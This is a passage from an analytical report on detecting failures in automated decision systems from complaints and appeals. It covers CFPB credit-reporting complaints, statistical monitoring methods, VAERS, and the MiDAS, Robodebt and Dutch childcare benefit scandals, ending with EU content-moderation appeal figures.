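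Complaints are unlikely to have grown faster at Experian alone, because the same people tend to complain about all three bureaus. In 2020, more than 85% of covered complaints came from people who had complained about more than one. If that was still roughly true in 2025, Equifax received much the same mix of good and bad complaints as Experian, and a surge in baseless ones should have lowered its rate too. This is the best evidence against the idea that complaint quality explains everything. It shows that the company matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that fear of the regulator explains the differences between companies.

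According to the CFPB, the bureaus closed more than 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. That is an increase of about 60%, but complaints roughly doubled, so the combined relief rate fell by perhaps a fifth. Experian reported relief in less than 1% of its cases, so nearly all of the 2.1 million must have come from Equifax and TransUnion. Readers can't tell from the total that Experian had almost stopped reporting corrections.

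The roughly 800,000 extra cases of relief could reflect well-founded complaints or accurate entries that were deleted because deletion was easy. The figures don't show which, because nobody checks the changes against independent evidence.

It is also unclear how much of the drops in reported relief at Experian and TransUnion was real, because companies did not all label relief in the same way. Experian could have kept correcting reports in 2025 while closing the complaints "with explanation", as Equifax did in 2022. The agency has the bureaus' letters and could settle this by repeating its search for words such as "delete".

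### Why complaints multiply

Complaints can increase even if errors and abuse don't. Since 2017 the CFPB's form has allowed people to complain about up to four companies in one session, and a credit reporting error often involves three bureaus and a furnisher. In 2020 people who complained about credit reporting filed an average of 3.41 such complaints each, compared with 1.13 for mortgages. Low mortgage rates and free weekly credit reports may also have led more people to check their files.

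The bureaus' own replies probably increased the number of complaints. The share of complaints from people who had complained before rose from about 35% in 2019 to more than 50% in 2021, after many people had received no real answer to their first complaint. A person with one wrong debt might file four complaints, get no useful reply and file four more. The bureaus would then have eight complaints with nearly identical wording, which looks like the work of a credit repair firm.

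Market research cited by the CFPB suggests that as many as 46,000 US businesses offer credit repair, most of them run by one person. The CFPB says that many charge illegal fees or mislead their customers. A study commissioned by the credit bureaus found that about 45% of complaints seemed to use a template, and treated this as a sign that credit repair firms were behind them.

In interviews with the CFPB, some people whose complaints the bureaus had attributed to such firms said they had written the complaint alone, using free government guidance. Others had taken a course or followed an influencer's advice. Some had hired a firm and knew it was complaining for them, while others had authorised a firm to act but didn't know about the complaint. Even the last group may have had real errors to dispute. A person who can't get a false debt removed has a good reason to pay someone else to try,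 and the bureaus' refusal to answer third parties gives those firms a reason to hide their involvement.

### Complaints written with AI

AI makes it even harder to guess who is behind a complaint. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated how much of the text in 687,241 consumer complaints to the CFPB came from AI. Their statistical method estimates the share across many complaints without judging any single one. It wrongly attributed to AI about 1.5% of the text written before ChatGPT appeared. The estimate reached 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later.

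AI use was slightly higher in areas where fewer people have a degree, at 19.9% compared with 17.4% elsewhere. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI might help people who would otherwise struggle to make their case. It may therefore reduce one of the biases in who complains, though they found less use outside big urban areas.

These estimates can't explain the surge of 2025. The data end in August 2024, by which time either AI use had almost levelled off or newer models had become harder to detect. The estimates also measure whether AI wrote a complaint, not whether the complaint was true. Someone disputing a genuine error may use ChatGPT for the same reason others use a sample letter.

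Liang and colleagues left open whether AI helps people win. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) describes research by Shin, Kim and Shin, which used observational data and experiments and found that complaints written with AI help were more likely to get relief from financial firms. If better wording can change the outcome while the facts stay the same, the relief rate depends partly on how well people write. This might improve accuracy if AI helps people include the account numbers and dates that a company needs, but it would reduce accuracy if the same polish also helped people remove true entries.

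Wang and colleagues studied 176,942 complaints about bank accounts to find what best predicted the company's response. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match), the identity of the company scored 0.51, while the specific problem the customer described scored 0.12. Bank of America typically paid money in 30% to 50% of cases, whereas Capital One generally paid in under 15%, and in later years under 5%. Banks have different customers and make different mistakes, so this doesn't prove that the banks would treat the same complaint differently. But the pattern matches what the CFPB found when it compared how the credit bureaus handled identical complaints.

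AI also makes the filters less reliable. In its 2023 report, the CFPB included a dispute letter written by ChatGPT and observed that people who separately ask for such letters may get many of the same phrases. A filter that looks for similar wording could then reject honest disputes from people who have no connection to each other.

### The changes of 2026

On February 4, 2026, the CFPB added three notices that people must click through before they can complain. The first, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026), states in capital letters that consumers must first dispute inaccurate information with the credit bureau, and warns that "premature submissions" slow the system. A week earlier, the agency had received a letter from the bureaus' trade group, which said the notices were needed because widespread misuse was diverting resources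 from legitimate complaints.

The National Consumer Law Center objected that the notices are also shown to people who want to complain about a mortgage or a debt collector. Wu said the law that created the CFPB does not require anyone to contact a credit bureau before complaining. But the CFPB finds support for its rule in a provision of the Fair Credit Reporting Act that sets out a special review for complaints from people who appear to have already filed a dispute.

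The agency had tried something similar when it began taking credit reporting complaints in 2012. It forwarded covered complaints to the bureaus only if people could give the tracking number of an earlier dispute. It dropped this requirement as too strict because some people had lost the number and others had been unable to file a dispute at all.

A rule that people must dispute first also depends on a reliable record of who has done so, and the bureaus' records differ widely. For covered complaints in 2020, Equifax reported a record of an earlier dispute in 70% of cases, Experian in 20% and TransUnion in 7%. Since mostly the same people were complaining about all three, the CFPB thought differences in the bureaus' processes were the likely cause. Based on TransUnion's records, a strict version of the rule would have excluded 93% of the complaints.

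On June 24, the CFPB announced further changes (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, 2026). With a new manual on how to use each closure category, companies' relief rates should be easier to compare. The agency also plans to check people's addresses and is considering new "administrative" responses, which would let a bureau return a complaint unanswered if the person hadn't disputed first or seemed to be abusing the process. Experian had argued in a public letter the previous July that it should not have to respond to individual complaints at all.

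Clearer definitions are an improvement, but wider use of administrative responses could make the relief rate misleading in a new way. As of 2022, the CFPB's public database omitted complaints that companies had returned with an administrative response. If a bureau receives 100 complaints and grants relief in 20, its relief rate is 20%. If it returns 50 of the others administratively and the database omits them, its published rate rises to 40%, although it still granted relief in only 20 cases.

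Extra steps may also fail to stop the firms they are aimed at. The CFPB has required people to log in since May 2022, yet credit reporting complaints rose from nearly one million in the year to September 2022 to more than five times that number in 2025. A business that files complaints for clients can learn a new procedure once and reuse it, while most consumers have to work it out from the beginning.

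The last big change came in August, when the CFPB decided to stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their problems. The CFPB objected that nobody verifies these accounts. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) adds the industry's complaints that people sometimes accuse the wrong company and that readers assume a government agency must have checked what it publishes. Many in the industry saw publication as an attempt to "name and shame" companies. The database itself continues because the law requires it.

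Consumer advocates warned that the CFPB's decision to stop posting complaint narratives would hide patterns of alleged misconduct, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, describes repeatedly using the narratives as a data reporter at ProPublica to find problems worth investigating. People had chosen to make these narratives public, an option they had had for more than a decade.

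Outsiders would also need the accounts to test the CFPB's claims about abuse. A researcher could use them to see how many complaints share a template, how many describe a specific error and how many were probably written with AI. The public can still count new complaints and see the outcome labels, which the companies control.

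## How separate disputes can be combined to detect a system failure

An organisation that handles disputes usually knows how many it received and how many it upheld. Both figures can stay almost the same while a system gets much worse. Disputes become more useful when someone sorts them by the people or companies they concern and compares each group with the rest.

### An invented example

Suppose an automated system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, each about a different person, and gets 3% of them wrong. Of the 30,000 people who receive a wrong decision, 2% dispute it. Of the 970,000 who receive a correct one, 0.5% also dispute it, because they misremember something or hope to win anyway. The organisation receives 600 justified disputes and 4,850 baseless ones, so 11% of the 5,450 disputes are justified.

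The next year, a software change doubles the error rate to 6%, and people dispute right and wrong decisions at the same rates as before. There are now 1,200 justified disputes and 4,700 baseless ones, 5,900 in total. The system has wronged 30,000 more people, but the number of disputes has risen by only 8%.

The number of disputes is a poor way to detect a system failure, because a smaller change than a doubled error rate could cause the same rise. If the error rate had stayed at 3% but a popular video had raised the share of correctly treated people who dispute from 0.5% to 0.55%, the total would have been 5,935 disputes.

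The justified share is much better, because it rises from 11% to 20%. But the organisation sees only the upheld share, which depends on how well it investigates. Suppose its investigators merely ask the source of the data, and so uphold only one in five justified disputes, and that they also uphold one in ten baseless ones, perhaps because the source missed a deadline. The upheld share would then rise from 11.1% to 12.0%. The process might even look accurate, because the first figure happens to match the true justified share, but it would almost completely miss the doubling.

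A random audit would show the rise in errors. If an auditor checked 1,000 decisions against good evidence each year, about 30 would be wrong in the first year and about 60 in the second. The first number would rarely be above 41 by chance, and the second would rarely be below 45. The audit would also provide an estimate of the error rate, which can't be calculated from the number of disputes or the share upheld. It involves fewer cases than investigating all 5,450 disputes, but the auditor has to find the evidence that a person disputing a decision might have sent in.

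An organisation that only wants an alarm could take the cheaper option of investigating a random 200 disputes very carefully each year. It could expect to find about 22 justified in the first year and 41 in the second. This comparison would still be misleading if the mix of people who dispute had changed.

### A fault that affects a small group

Now suppose the overall error rate is still 3%, but the system gets half its decisions wrong for one group of 1,000 people, such as the customers of a small loan servicer. An audit of 1,000 decisions out of a million would include about one person from that group. Even if the auditor found an error in that person's case, it would look like any of the other 30 errors in the audit.

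Everyone can file a dispute, so disputes cover the whole million. If the people in this group dispute at the same rates as everyone else, the 500 who were wronged will file 10 disputes and the other 500 will file two or three, or about 12 in total. A group of the same size with the ordinary error rate would file about 5. An analyst who sorted the disputes by loan servicer could notice the difference without already suspecting a particular servicer.

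But 12 disputes where we'd expect 5 is weaker evidence than it seems. A group that normally files about 5 will file 12 or more by chance roughly one time in a hundred. If the million people divide into 1,000 groups of this size, about ten groups will reach 12 with nothing wrong. If the faulty group also reaches 12, it will be one of about eleven on the analyst's list. About four times in ten, it will fall short of 12 and won't be on the list.

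The analyst could then check 20 random people from each of the eleven groups, a total of 220 cases, rather than the 20,000 needed to check 20 people from each of the 1,000 groups. In the faulty group, about 10 of the 20 would have errors, while each of the others would usually have none or one. So even a weak signal from disputes can save an auditor a lot of work, as long as someone carries out the audit.

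Waiting for more disputes would also help. By the time an ordinary group had filed 50, the faulty one would have filed about 115, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. But the longer an overseer waits, the more people are left with wrong decisions.

### Comparing who reports with who is affected

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) presents a statistical method for finding groups that are overrepresented in a database of individual reports about one system. The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all the people the system deals with. If people over 65 are 4% of a bank's loan applicants but file 7% of the reports about its loan algorithm, they file 1.75 times as many reports as expected from their share of applicants.

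A disproportionate number of reports from older applicants might mean that the algorithm wrongs them more often, or only that they are more willing to report. To account for this, the method uses the *report-to-incidence ratio*, the number of reports divided by the number of people actually harmed. If a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants and receives 200 reports, the ratio is 0.2. The ratio includes baseless reports, so it is not the same as the reporting rate among people who were harmed.

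A group can file more than its share of reports because it suffers more harm or because it has a higher ratio. These two factors multiply:

*overrepresentation = relative risk × (the group's ratio ÷ the average ratio)*

Relative risk here means how often the system harms members of the group, compared with the average for everyone. Nobody knows the group's ratio, but an analyst might be willing to assume that it is at most *b* times the average. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of people, then

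*relative risk ≥ β / b*.

For example, suppose no group's ratio is more than 1.25 times the average, and a test shows that one group files at least 1.75 times its share of reports. The system must then harm that group at least 40% more often than average (1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4).

In the invented example, the loan servicer's customers are 0.1% of the people and file about 0.23% of the disputes, so β is about 2.3. If we assume that their ratio is no higher than average (*b* = 1), the system must wrong them at least 2.3 times as often as average. The true figure is almost 17 times. The bound is correct but far too low because most disputes are baseless and come from every group at about the same rate. Baseless disputes can make a serious fault look mild even when nobody is trying to manipulate the results.

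With stronger assumptions, the same comparison can give the share of a group that was harmed. Suppose a group files 1.5 times as many reports as its share of the population would predict. If its unharmed members report at the average rate for the whole population and its harmed members report at twice that rate, then half of the group must have been harmed, because an equal mix of the two averages 1.5 times the population rate.

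### Testing while reports arrive

To find a fault early, an overseer has to check the data repeatedly. A standard statistical test is designed for a single check, so repeating it after every report adds a new chance of a false alarm each time and will eventually produce one. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the overall chance of a false alarm however long the monitoring continues.

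One of their tests works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets, report by report, that the next one will come from a particular group. The bets make money on average only if the group's share of reports exceeds the chosen threshold. If it doesn't, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten, so reaching $10 is some evidence that the share is above the threshold.

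Testing many groups brings back the problem of the eleven suspicious groups. A Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. With 29 groups and a total risk of 10%, each gambler has to reach $290 instead of $10. A gambler with a real advantage can reinvest the winnings, so at a steady rate of growth, reaching $290 takes only about two and a half times as long as reaching $10. In experiments, the correction delayed alarms only slightly.

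If a system harms two groups at the same rate, the tests will usually detect the harm to the larger group first. This method may therefore be slowest to detect harm to the people an ordinary audit is most likely to miss.

### Vaccine side effects as a model

The most developed example of this kind of monitoring is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run jointly by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration. Patients can report side effects voluntarily, but vaccine manufacturers and healthcare professionals also have a duty to report them, so a side effect can enter the database even if the patient never connects it with the vaccine, whereas a credit dispute usually depends on the affected person noticing the error.

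In their proposal for aggregated individual reporting, Dai and colleagues explain that VAERS has both revealed new side effects and helped researchers understand ones that doctors had already noticed. In early 2021, for example, doctors described individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers later analysed reports from many people and found that the risk was concentrated in young men.

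To see whether their method could have found this sooner, Dai and colleagues replayed the VAERS reports of myocarditis in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set a threshold of β = 2, which assumes that no group files baseless reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. With β = 3, it flagged them on April 5 and May 15.

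The result did not depend much on the order of the reports. The researchers shuffled them 100 times, and the betting test raised an alarm within 100 reports in about 80 of those shuffles.

This result is impressive, but the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. A monitor that tracked hundreds of side effects at once would need more evidence before raising an alarm about any one of them. They also had no vaccination figures for each combination of age and sex, so they estimated them by multiplying the share in each age band by the share of each sex. A doctor can diagnose myocarditis, so reports of it are probably more reliable than claims that a lender recorded a payment wrongly.

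### Mortgage refusals

Mortgage decisions are a closer comparison for automated systems and a harder test. The researchers used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants at three of the largest US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. An earlier investigation had found large racial disparities in that year's loan approvals, even among applicants with similar finances.

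No database of reports about these refusals existed, so the researchers simulated one. They assumed that only refused applicants would report, and tried three reporting patterns. In the first, 90% of refused applicants with healthy debt ratios reported, compared with 10% of those with the worst ratios. In the second, every refused applicant reported. The third swapped the first pattern's percentages.

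The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports. "Relative risk" is the true relative risk for the first group the test flagged, which the researchers could calculate because they had the full data.

| Who reports | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy debt ratios | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
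| Everyone who was refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with the worst debt ratios | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

In every case, the group the test picked out had on average suffered at least 65% more of these refusals than applicants in general. A higher threshold found somewhat worse-affected groups but took 11 to 26 times as many reports. In one of the 100 trials behind the 16,425 figure, the test still hadn't raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. The researchers recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it later, which their tests allow.

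Alarms came soonest when most reports came from people with weak finances, whose refusals did not count as harm, so a fast alarm is not a sign of a serious fault. The problem was much worse with a quicker test whose guarantee is only approximate. At a threshold of 1.6, that test needed 271 reports under the last pattern, but the groups it picked had an average relative risk of 1.05, barely worse than anyone else's. The betting test needed 1,688 reports and picked groups with an average relative risk of 1.71.

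The formula can't fully explain the good results in the table. Under the last pattern, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average. With β at 1.8, the formula guarantees a relative risk of only 1.8 / 2.7, or about 0.67, so the group could be less affected than average. The test still picked out badly affected groups, but it might not with other data.

The definition of harm is also debatable. A lender might refuse someone with a healthy debt ratio for another reason, such as a history of missed payments. The experiment shows that reports could reveal a disparity between groups, but someone would still have to find out whether the refusals were wrong.

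### What reports alone cannot settle

The most important assumption is the limit on how much more readily one group reports than another. In the invented example, suppose a credit repair firm signs up customers of a second loan servicer, which also has 1,000 customers but only the ordinary 3% error rate. If the firm raises the share of correctly treated customers who file disputes from 0.5% to 1.5%, this second group will file about 15 disputes, more than the 12 from the group in which half the decisions are wrong.

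To find the faulty servicer, someone has to check individual cases against evidence from outside the dispute system. Collecting more disputes would only show more precisely how many disputes each group files.

Coordinated disputes are also a problem because the basic version of the method treats reports as independent draws from one stable population. If one firm sends a thousand letters in the same week, they are closer to a single decision than to a thousand independent reports. Dai and colleagues note that other statistical models could relax this assumption, but an analyst would still need to know something about how the reports came about.

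One person who reports often can distort a small collection of reports. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied comments that doctors at a large US hospital system left about an AI scribe. The data covered 50,123 appointments and 470 doctors, but only 55 doctors left comments, on fewer than 1% of the appointments. One of them wrote 151 of the 467 comments.

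The researchers removed comments that had nothing to do with safety and used software to sort the remaining 390 by topic. The largest topic was medication errors, with 72 comments, followed by details missing from sleep medicine notes, such as a patient's symptoms or the phone number of a sleep centre, with 67. Most of the sleep medicine comments seem to have come from a single specialist, so they don't show that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at anything else, though it may well have made all of those mistakes. A simple attempt to correct for doctors who commented unusually often did not work. We also can't conclude that the scribe worked well for the 415 doctors who wrote nothing, because a doctor can correct a note without reporting the mistake.

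Comparing groups also can't reveal a fault that affects everyone equally. If a system's error rate doubles for every group, each group's share of the reports can stay the same. An overseer would need to compare reports over time instead, as *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) did with posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about emotional engagement with the chatbot, such as using it for mental health support, began to increase in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o and long before the subject attracted wide public attention. However, a change in posts over time may also reflect a change in who is posting.

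An administrator can sometimes influence who reports, instead of only correcting for it afterwards. In a 2025 workshop paper on designing these mechanisms, Dai and colleagues describe the linked problems of choosing rewards that encourage people to submit good reports and then drawing reliable conclusions from reports that are not a random sample. The paper is work in progress and more a research plan than a solution, with a general model of how people interact with a reporting system and some simple examples.

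One possible reward is a payment to people whose reports turn out to describe a real problem. Going by Shavell's model, this could work better than making every report easier, because the payment increases what a wronged person can expect to gain but offers little to someone whose claim is baseless. It might prompt reports from some of the 98% of wronged people who say nothing in the invented example. However, the administrator has to be able to recognise a real problem. If a credit bureau paid only for errors that furnishers admitted, it would attract more reports of errors that furnishers already correct, but few reports of errors that can't be seen in the furnishers' own records.

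An administrator could also show people what others have reported. This might encourage someone who had assumed a problem was a one-off to report it, but it might also lead people to repeat a popular complaint. Dai and colleagues list such feedback loops as an open question. Their idea of checking some of the reports seems the most promising option. It would show how often each group's reports are justified, although it wouldn't reveal how many harmed people stayed silent.

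### How the CFPB compared furnishers

The CFPB, a credit regulator, suggested a simpler version of this comparison in 2012, before any of this research. It proposed comparing furnishers by disputes per thousand accounts, which treats each furnisher as a group and its accounts as the population. It had found that dispute rates among the 100 largest furnishers generally ranged from 0.5 to 20 per thousand accounts.

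Much of that range reflects the type of account, because people dispute collection accounts about six times as often as card accounts. A rate of 8 per thousand would be normal for a debt collector but alarming for a card issuer. Rates also vary with the furnisher's size. The ten largest furnishers averaged 2 disputes per thousand accounts, while those ranked 51st to 100th averaged 4.7, partly because smaller furnishers are more often collection agencies or lenders to people with poor credit. The CFPB's proposal to compare each furnisher with others of similar type and size accounted for both differences.

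In December 2014, the CFPB (2014) announced that it would require the major credit bureaus to submit regular accuracy reports. These would list the furnishers and industries with the most disputes, and the furnishers with unusually many disputes for their industry. A list of the furnishers with the most disputes is not very informative by itself, because the ten largest furnishers supplied more than half of all accounts and could top the list even with low dispute rates. Comparing furnishers within an industry is much closer to the 2012 suggestion, provided that the bureaus divide the number of disputes by the number of accounts.

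The agency also wanted the bureaus to act on what they found. The CFPB's director, Richard Cordray, quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster, said that if a furnisher's dispute rate stayed far above that of its peers, "we expect the company to do something about it". The bureau was supposed to go well beyond the ordinary dispute procedure by investigating the source of the disputes and fixing the problem, and it might have to stop accepting the furnisher's data.

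In March 2017, the CFPB reported that at least one credit bureau had begun looking for furnishers that did not answer disputes or whose answers followed a suspicious pattern. The credit bureau told these furnishers its concerns and asked them to find the cause and correct their practices. If a furnisher did not, the credit bureau could stop accepting its data.

A furnisher's answers are a useful signal because they depend less on who chooses to dispute. Suppose a furnisher confirms every entry in 100 disputes in a row. If a proper investigation would find errors in even 5% of them, the chance of this is less than 1%. A credit repair firm could make this calculation misleading by sending 100 baseless disputes, but the bureau could check a few cases with good documents to find out whether that had happened.

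The CFPB found that monitoring had increased the share of disputes that furnishers investigated and answered on time, and had led to the removal of data from furnishers that refused to investigate reasonably. The removals are probably the clearest example of separate credit disputes leading to action against a source of errors. Dropping a furnisher can also protect people who never filed a dispute, because its entries are removed from their reports too.

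However, most of the benefits the CFPB described were better answers to disputes. It did not say how many furnishers the bureaus had warned or dropped, or measure whether the remaining data had become more accurate. At least one bureau still had no procedure for monitoring furnishers' disputes, and the agency told it to create one. Some furnishers had also failed to examine their disputes for root causes or to check the data they supplied.

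Sorting disputes by furnisher will also miss many of the bureau's own mistakes. If a bureau's software puts accounts in the wrong people's files, the resulting disputes will concern many different banks and debt collectors, and perhaps no single company will stand out. Some matching errors may produce no disputes, such as when a bureau accidentally puts part of a person's history in a separate "orphan" file, which the person would not see when requesting a credit report.

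Checking finished credit reports can reveal some of these errors. CFPB examiners found that at least one bureau did not test samples of its finished reports for accuracy. By 2017, one or more bureaus had introduced tests for mixed files and were using the results to trace errors to their source. The CFPB (2017) said the companies were also improving their systems to prevent the same mistakes from recurring. This combination of dispute monitoring and direct checks resembles the two-step search in the invented example, though the CFPB did not say how many reports the bureaus tested or how many errors they found.

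The progress did not last everywhere. Cooley's *CFPB’s Spring Supervisory Highlights Report Reinforces Focus on Consumer Reporting, Furnisher Activities* (2024) reports that the agency again criticised the monitoring of dispute trends in 2021 and 2022. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2024) reports that examinations completed between April and December 2023 found credit reporting companies were still not monitoring disputes adequately.

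In some cases, the companies had data showing that, for several months, certain furnishers had ignored all or nearly all disputes or had answered every dispute in the same way. The companies still included those furnishers' data in people's reports. They failed to act on a pattern that anyone reading the disputes together could have seen without complicated statistics. The agency does not name the companies, which may include specialist firms as well as the three main bureaus.

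The CFPB told the bureaus to identify unreliable furnishers and take corrective action. A year later, its order against Equifax imposed a similar duty. It is unclear how closely anyone now supervises this work. The agency collected the accuracy reports through its examinations, which the stop-work order of February 2025 may have interrupted. The bureaus still have all the data they need to compare furnishers, because every dispute they forward and every answer they receive identifies the furnisher.

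## What appeals against automated decisions have exposed and missed

Credit bureaus judge disputes about their own reports, but people can often challenge government decisions before an independent tribunal that gives reasons for its rulings. An overseer should therefore be able to learn more from these appeals. Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands each ran a benefits system that wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud or of owing money. People could appeal in all three places, yet the systems ran for about two years or much longer. Either the appeals contained too little information to expose the fault, or nobody had to act on what they contained.

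### Michigan's fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) processed unemployment insurance claims. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, it flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state had designed it to operate without human oversight, Bridge Michigan reports.

The best documented fault in MiDAS was in simple arithmetic, not machine learning. People claim unemployment benefits by the week, but MiDAS often averaged their wages over a whole quarter. For example, a welder might earn $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose his job and claim benefits for the other seven. His average over the quarter is $600 a week, so he appears to have been working during the weeks he claimed for.

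People who appealed fraud findings from Michigan's automated unemployment system usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) describes a February 2016 state audit that found only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. Open Minds calls this a 92% error rate, but the figure covers only people who appealed.

Unusually, the success rate of these appeals can be compared with other figures, because the state reviewed its old decisions. One review found that 93% of the accusations it checked were wrong. A later one, which seems to have covered different cases, had reached 14,454 of 28,000 by May 2017 and reversed 47.5% of them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The success rate of appeals was close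 to the error rate in the first review and almost double the reversal rate in the second.

Even the reversals are an imperfect count of errors. Averaged wages led to 72% of the reversals in the later review, or nearly 5,000 cases. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't cooperate. Some of the people it cleared may have been working, just as credit bureaus delete some accurate entries that they can't verify.

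The appeals the agency received were informative, but it made filing one hard. A second audit, in April 2016, found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. The agency had already stopped making fraud decisions automatically in August 2015, before either audit came out. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging. By August 2017 the agency had finished its review and was refunding more than $20.8 million, as it announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Because these refunds came from the agency's own review, people didn't each have to win an appeal to get one.

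### Robodebt

Australia made a very similar mistake with annual figures. Its Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax data evenly over the year and automatically issued a debt notice if the result didn't match the fortnightly earnings the person had reported.

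This was also a simple rule. An annual average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it can't prove that they were overpaid for it. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* adds that the scheme in effect made recipients prove they owed nothing. The scheme wrongly recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), and several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

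Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. From 2016 the tribunal repeatedly questioned the legal basis for averaging. In March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. A minister in a later government said in the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the Royal Commission had counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal objected to averaging.

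That is about one case for every 900 people from whom the government wrongly recovered money. Many others may have complained to the department without going to the tribunal, so this isn't a reporting rate. But the tribunal cases were more than enough to find the fault. Unlike the two-digit codes that furnishers send to Equifax, Carney's rulings explained what was wrong and why the same reasoning would apply to other people's debts.

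The department neither appealed against these rulings nor followed them. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". An appeal would have taken the cases to the tribunal's second tier and made them public. By accepting each defeat, the government lost one debt and avoided a public ruling on all the others. This is a nearly pure example of what the absorption view describes, even though the reviewers were independent and gave good reasons.

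The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. The staff had other work, but they did not need to read every decision. One person sorting the decisions by subject could have noticed that the tribunal kept rejecting the same calculation.

Several other bodies looked into Robodebt while it was running. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that it still continued until 2019. That year a challenge reached the Federal Court, which found the scheme unlawful. The Australian Government has since acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped it long before then. It accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only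 in principle. Several recommendations are meant to prevent officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions again.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

Dutch courts, by contrast, mostly did not side with parents in the childcare benefit scandal. The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Between 2004 and 2019 it stopped their benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over very small mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

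The tax office's system was the only one of the three to use a learned model, a risk-scoring algorithm trained on past cases that helped select which applications officials should examine. NL Times (2020) reports that from 2012 the tax office treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of the childcare cost themselves, and that it regarded dual nationality as suspicious. The tax office gave parents no reasons when it stopped their benefits.

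The model affected whom officials investigated, but much of the damage came afterwards, from a harsh all-or-nothing rule. Under that rule, a mother who received €10,000 for childcare but couldn't show that she had paid the last €200 of her own share would owe the full €10,000. If she appealed, a judge who accepted the rule would confirm the debt because she couldn't account for the €200. An overseer who tracked the share of decisions upheld on appeal would conclude that the tax office was usually right.

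The first parliamentary inquiry found that even judges had helped leave parents powerless to fight back, as Dutch News' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports. The highest administrative court changed its position only in October 2019. A second parliamentary inquiry, into how the scandal could have happened, concluded that the judiciary had offered no protection and that the hunt for fraudsters had gone largely unnoticed for years, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

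The disputes contained information about the fault, but it was not visible in their outcomes. Someone who read the parents' letters together could have seen that tiny mistakes led to huge demands. The bias in who got investigated would have been harder to see, since a parent can't tell from one letter that a second nationality had made officials suspicious. Detecting that bias requires comparing groups, preferably including families the tax office never investigated.

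### Moderation appeals in the European Union

Social media platforms use learned models to make far more decisions than any of these governments did. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users appeal to the platform when it removes a post or closes an account. In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

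Meta publishes some of the most detailed figures. The table uses its *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June 2025. Some appeals and reversals relate to decisions made before that period, so the percentages are approximate.

| Instagram's decision | Number | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed an account | 43.7 million | 11.9 million (27%) | 4.6 million (39%) |
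| Removed a post, any reason | 14.3 million | 1.5 million (10%) | 559,393 (37%) |
| Removed a post for adult nudity or sexual activity | 1.70 million | 364,143 (21%) | 215,448 (59%) |
| Demoted a post for adult nudity or sexual activity | 1.85 million | 489 (0.03%) | 258 (53%) |

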